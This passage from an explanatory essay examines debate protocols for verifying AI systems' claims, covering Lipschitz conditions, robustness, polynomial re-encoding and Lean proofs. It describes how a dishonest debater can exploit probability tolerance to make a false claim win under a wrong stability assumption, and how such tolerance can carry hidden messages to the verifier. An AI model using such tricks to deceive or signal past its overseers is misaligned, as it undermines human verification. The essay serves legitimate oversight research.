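If fragile arguments are rejected, the arguments that remain have to be longer. In the software example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. That is feasible for a contract with 1,000 passages, but may be impossible for a conclusion that an AI system reached through shortcuts it learned from enormous amounts of data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed this as an open problem in 2024. A very capable system may quickly carry out computations for which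 there is no argument short enough for people to check.

### When the judge's answers are random

People also don't always agree with one another, or with themselves. The 2024 protocol for this case treats each answer as a random draw, as if developers had asked a randomly chosen person. It requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of a "yes" from the judge changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that the computation's final answer is "yes" changes by less than K × δ. K plays a similar role to ρ, but it covers the whole computation instead of one step.

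Brown-Cohen and colleagues show why they need this condition by comparing two statistics about a survey. Small errors in individual answers hardly affect the average, but they can make the XOR unreliable. The XOR is 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd and 0 if it is even. With 99 people and an independent 1% chance of error on each answer, the XOR is wrong 43% of the time.

In each round of this protocol, Alice gives the probability that the next step of the computation is 1, and the debaters jointly draw a random number that decides the result. Bob can stop the debate at any point to object to her probability. If he does, the verifier samples the judge's answer many times and rules against Alice if her probability is off by 1/(600K) or more.

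When the judge's answers are random, fragile arguments again require a lot of work, because the number of samples grows with K². With the constants printed in the paper, it is already around 20 million when K is 1. The method saves work on a long enough computation if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. For the vote of 50 out of 99, K is about 50, so K² alone is 2,500, far more than the 99 papers.

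The protocol also takes K as given and never tests whether the computation satisfies the condition. Suppose a plan has to pass 1,000 checks, and a randomly chosen person would approve each one with a probability of 99.88%. The plan then passes all of them only 30% of the time, but Alice falsely claims that it passes at least two-thirds of the time. The designers have assumed that K is 1, when it is actually in the hundreds.

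Alice gives a probability of 100% for every check, which is off by 0.12 percentage points each time. The verifier rules against her only if she is off by at least 0.17 points. Bob therefore loses if he objects, and he also loses if he doesn't, because the computation then runs to the end with every check approved. A false promise about K lets a false claim win every time here, whereas prover-estimator debate stays sound without stability.

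One can calculate K for a plain vote, but this is much harder for an ordinary plan in natural language. The example in the 2024 paper is a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The judge decides, among other things, whether each study has clear methodological flaws, and the remaining studies go into a statistical analysis. K will be high if the result depends on one large study that people disagree about, but nobody knows whether there is such a study until most of the analysis is done.

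In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate the protocol with the same condition as a premise. They examine another use of the tolerance that Alice exploits above. Many slightly different probabilities are accurate enough to win, so Alice can choose among them to send the verifier information unrelated to the question under debate. The amount of information she can send this way may grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

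As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues add a check for discrepancies that persist over many rounds. It might also catch the Alice who reports 100% every time, since her errors are all in the same direction. But they designed the check to limit hidden messages, and the designers wouldn't learn the value of K from it.

### Robustness and repeated questions

Chen and colleagues also assume robustness for their single-prover method. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so one early error could change everything that follows. Their definition counts this as one error, provided the judge's answers to the changed questions are correct. They leave the question of which realistic tasks are robust in this sense to future work.

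Their opening example is again a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. But their method for robust computations doesn't reduce the work of checking such a contract, because a single wrong answer changes the verdict.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against random mistakes by the judges but does not help expose a dishonest prover. If five people judge each of the 1,000 passages, three false answers out of 5,000 are enough to change the verdict, provided they concern the same passage. The share of false answers that a liar needs falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, and the sensitivity ρ rises from 1,000 to about 1,667.

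### Re-encoding the argument

Another kind of redundancy does expose a liar, because it spreads every error over almost the whole argument. We can give each line of the 1,024-line proof its own label of ten binary digits, and assign that label the value 1 if the line is correct and 0 if it isn't. Exactly one polynomial in ten variables takes these values at the labels and never raises a variable to a power above one. It is called the multilinear extension of the values. We can also evaluate it at points that aren't labels, for instance by letting each variable be any whole number from 0 to 1,008 and calculating modulo the prime 1,009.

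The polynomial equals 1 everywhere if all the lines are correct, but differs from 1 at about 99% of the points if a single line is wrong. Asking about one random point would therefore almost certainly expose the error, while checking one random line would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

Irving had this re-encoding in mind when he insisted, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, that Alice must also be able to answer her subclaims. She may not be able to after re-encoding, because the value of the polynomial at a random point is a weighted sum that generally involves all 1,024 entries. Without some shortcut, she has to know whether every line is correct before she can answer a single subclaim. If the table is too large to write down, she may be unable to answer any of them, even if she knows by other means that the original claim is true. The judge is in a worse position,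 because he can say whether line 500 is correct but can't make sense of a question about a point that corresponds to no line.

Chen and colleagues build a second method on the same kind of structure, for computations that need not be robust. They assume that the judge's answers fit a polynomial of low degree, and that the verifier can ask for its value at any point. The method works as follows:

1. The AI system commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions in its computation, and to another that encodes the answers.
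2. It proves cryptographically that these questions and answers lead to its output.
3. The verifier picks a random point, and the AI system reveals the value of both polynomials there.
4. The verifier asks the oracle one question to confirm that the two values match.

If the recorded answers don't come from the oracle, the values fail to match at almost every point, so a single question is nearly always enough to detect this. This would work even for a contract in which every passage matters, but it requires someone or something that can answer the question in the last step. A computer that holds a whole database can do this, because any database has an extension of this kind. Chen and colleagues see the method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, but they do not show that human judgment is such an oracle.

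This second method doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it drops the black-box assumption. Classical results on checking proofs also depend on dropping it. According to the PCP theorem, a verifier can get substantial evidence about whether a suitably encoded proof is correct by reading only three randomly chosen bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods could work for human judgment, because one would more or less have to read the code that implements it.

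### Formal proof

Mathematics does have rules that a computer can read. The proof assistant Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Alice supplies a Lean proof of a mathematical subclaim, nobody has to sample its steps and risk missing a single error that would invalidate it.

This would settle the RSA-2048 example. The honest debater could supply a Lean proof that the primality test is correct, and any computer can run the test. The dishonest debater can't do the same, because one of her two steps is false and Lean accepts no proof of a false statement unless the program has a bug or someone has added a false axiom.

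Lean can also help with arguments that are only partly mathematical. Suppose an argument is a conjunction of 100 steps, 97 of which are mathematical. After Lean has verified those, the judge only has to assess the other three steps and the claim that the formal statements mean what Alice says they mean. The sensitivity falls from 100 to 4, which is low enough to pass the check.

The claim about meaning needs attention, as the work on doubly-efficient debate illustrates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized their theorem about random judges in Lean, mainly to learn the language. The formal protocol differs slightly from the one in the paper. It takes its random numbers from outside instead of from the debaters, and some of the constants are different. The researchers advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal constants. Anyone relying on the Lean proof would have to confirm that it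 covers the version they intend to use. The theorem also assumes the Lipschitz condition, so the proof can't show that any particular plan satisfies it.

Most of the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano could not have been fully checked by a proof assistant such as Lean. In the physics puzzles, formalizing an argument in Lean would have stopped a player from using "the iceberg" in two senses, because Lean requires a single definition. But Lean could not have checked whether the equations described the iceberg in the puzzle.
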